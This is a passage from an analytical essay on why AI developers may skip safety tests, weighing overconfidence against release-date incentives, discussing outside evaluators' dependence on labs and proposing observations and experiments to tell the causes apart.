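Separate testers help most if they can insist on a test or delay a release. They help less if they report to someone responsible for the launch date, because they may share that person's reasons to hurry. One former OpenAI employee recalled that it was hard to tell what the company had promised to do about safety, or who was doing it. In such a company, engineers may skip a test because they assume someone else is running it.

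After one of its safety leaders left in July 2026, OpenAI put his teams under Mia Glaese, who also leads its alignment work, according to Gizmodo. This could make it easier to act on test results, but it also put the people who try to make models behave well and the people who check them under the same manager. In August, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which oversaw catastrophic risks. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says this plausibly makes future harm more likely. But OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests in September, so it had not stopped testing.

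Outside evaluators did not build the model and have no launch to protect, but they depend on the lab for access. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early to mid-2023, before their release, but labs then seem to have given it no special access to new models for about a year. Anthropic said that working with METR had required a lot of engineering support, so outside tests take up the lab's engineering time even if the evaluator charges nothing. An evaluator who can use only the filtered model cannot find out what the model would do if the filters failed.

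Outside evaluators also depend on the lab to tell them when something has changed. A lab will probably tell them about a major new model, but it is least likely to mention an update that its own staff are sure is harmless, which is where overconfidence would do the most damage. An agreement that let evaluators choose some updates at random from a complete list of changes would avoid this problem.

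### How incentives can produce confidence

People find it easier to believe what they would like to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A developer close to a release date would like the latest update to be safe, so they may accept a good test result at once but look for a flaw in the test if the result is bad. After a few such decisions, they could sincerely believe that the risk is 2% when it is 10%. Panko suggests that people trust their spreadsheets because they do not want to test them, which is also motivated reasoning.

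Both explanations apply in this case. The developer skips the test because they are overconfident, and they are overconfident partly because they have something to lose by testing.

Incentives can be hard to separate from overconfidence. OpenAI released its o1 model with safety results from a different version. In December 2024, one of its engineers explained that progress was so fast that the company had to write more system cards, and that the tests were meant mainly to certify that models were not dangerous. He seems to have thought both that time was short and that rough results were good enough. The second belief may have been reasonable, since a model far below a danger threshold does not need a precise score, but being short of time also gave people a reason to believe it.

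Promotions and resignations can leave a company with more confident decision-makers even if nobody's views change. Gruschke and Jørgensen describe research in which managers thought software developers were more skilled when the developers gave overconfident estimates. If labs favor confident people for promotion in the same way, those people will tend to end up making release decisions. Resignations could have a similar effect if the most worried staff are the most likely to leave.

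A lab could test for motivated reasoning by asking two groups to estimate the chance that an update has weakened safety. One group would be the people responsible for the release, and the other would be equally skilled staff with the same information but no stake in the release. Suppose 10% of such updates turn out to have weakened safety. If the first group says 3% and the second says 9%, the incentive is probably distorting the first group's judgement. If both say 3%, they are overconfident for some other reason, such as lack of feedback.

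### Observations that would separate the explanations

| Observation | If overconfidence is the cause | If incentives are the cause | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers see how often similar updates have failed | They test more | They test about as much as before | Nobody seems to have tried this with AI developers. In Goo's spreadsheet study, feedback reduced confidence somewhat but did not significantly reduce errors. |
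| Someone offers a free test that causes no delay | They accept, unless they are almost certain that nothing is wrong | They accept if price or delay was the obstacle, and refuse if they fear a bad result | Programmers in Beller and colleagues' study seldom ran tests that took only seconds, but many could leave the tests to a server. |
| Delay becomes more expensive | Skipping changes little if people stop testing once they feel sure | Skipping rises, even if confidence stays the same | OpenAI reportedly cut testing time in 2025 as competition grew, but OpenAI accepted costly delays in August 2026. No public data compare individual updates. |
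| Companies run tests privately and do not publish them | Uncommon, because they see no need to test | Common, especially when the results are bad | OpenAI has published some bad results. Outsiders cannot count the tests that companies keep private. |

No row is decisive by itself. Overconfident developers who weigh costs will also skip more tests when delay becomes more expensive, so researchers would have to measure confidence too. Motivated reasoning complicates the top row, because developers who do not want to test may dispute the failure rates or insist that their update is different. A company may also keep good results private to avoid helping competitors or attackers.

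An outside group could learn more from offering a lab free tests if it varied the terms. It could offer to test a random half of the lab's minor updates and show the results only to the lab, and offer to test the other half on condition that the group publishes the results. It would run the tests after release to avoid delays. A lab that accepted the private tests but refused the public ones would be worried about publication. A lab that refused both might be almost certain that the updates were safe, or it might not want to learn of a fault it would have to fix.
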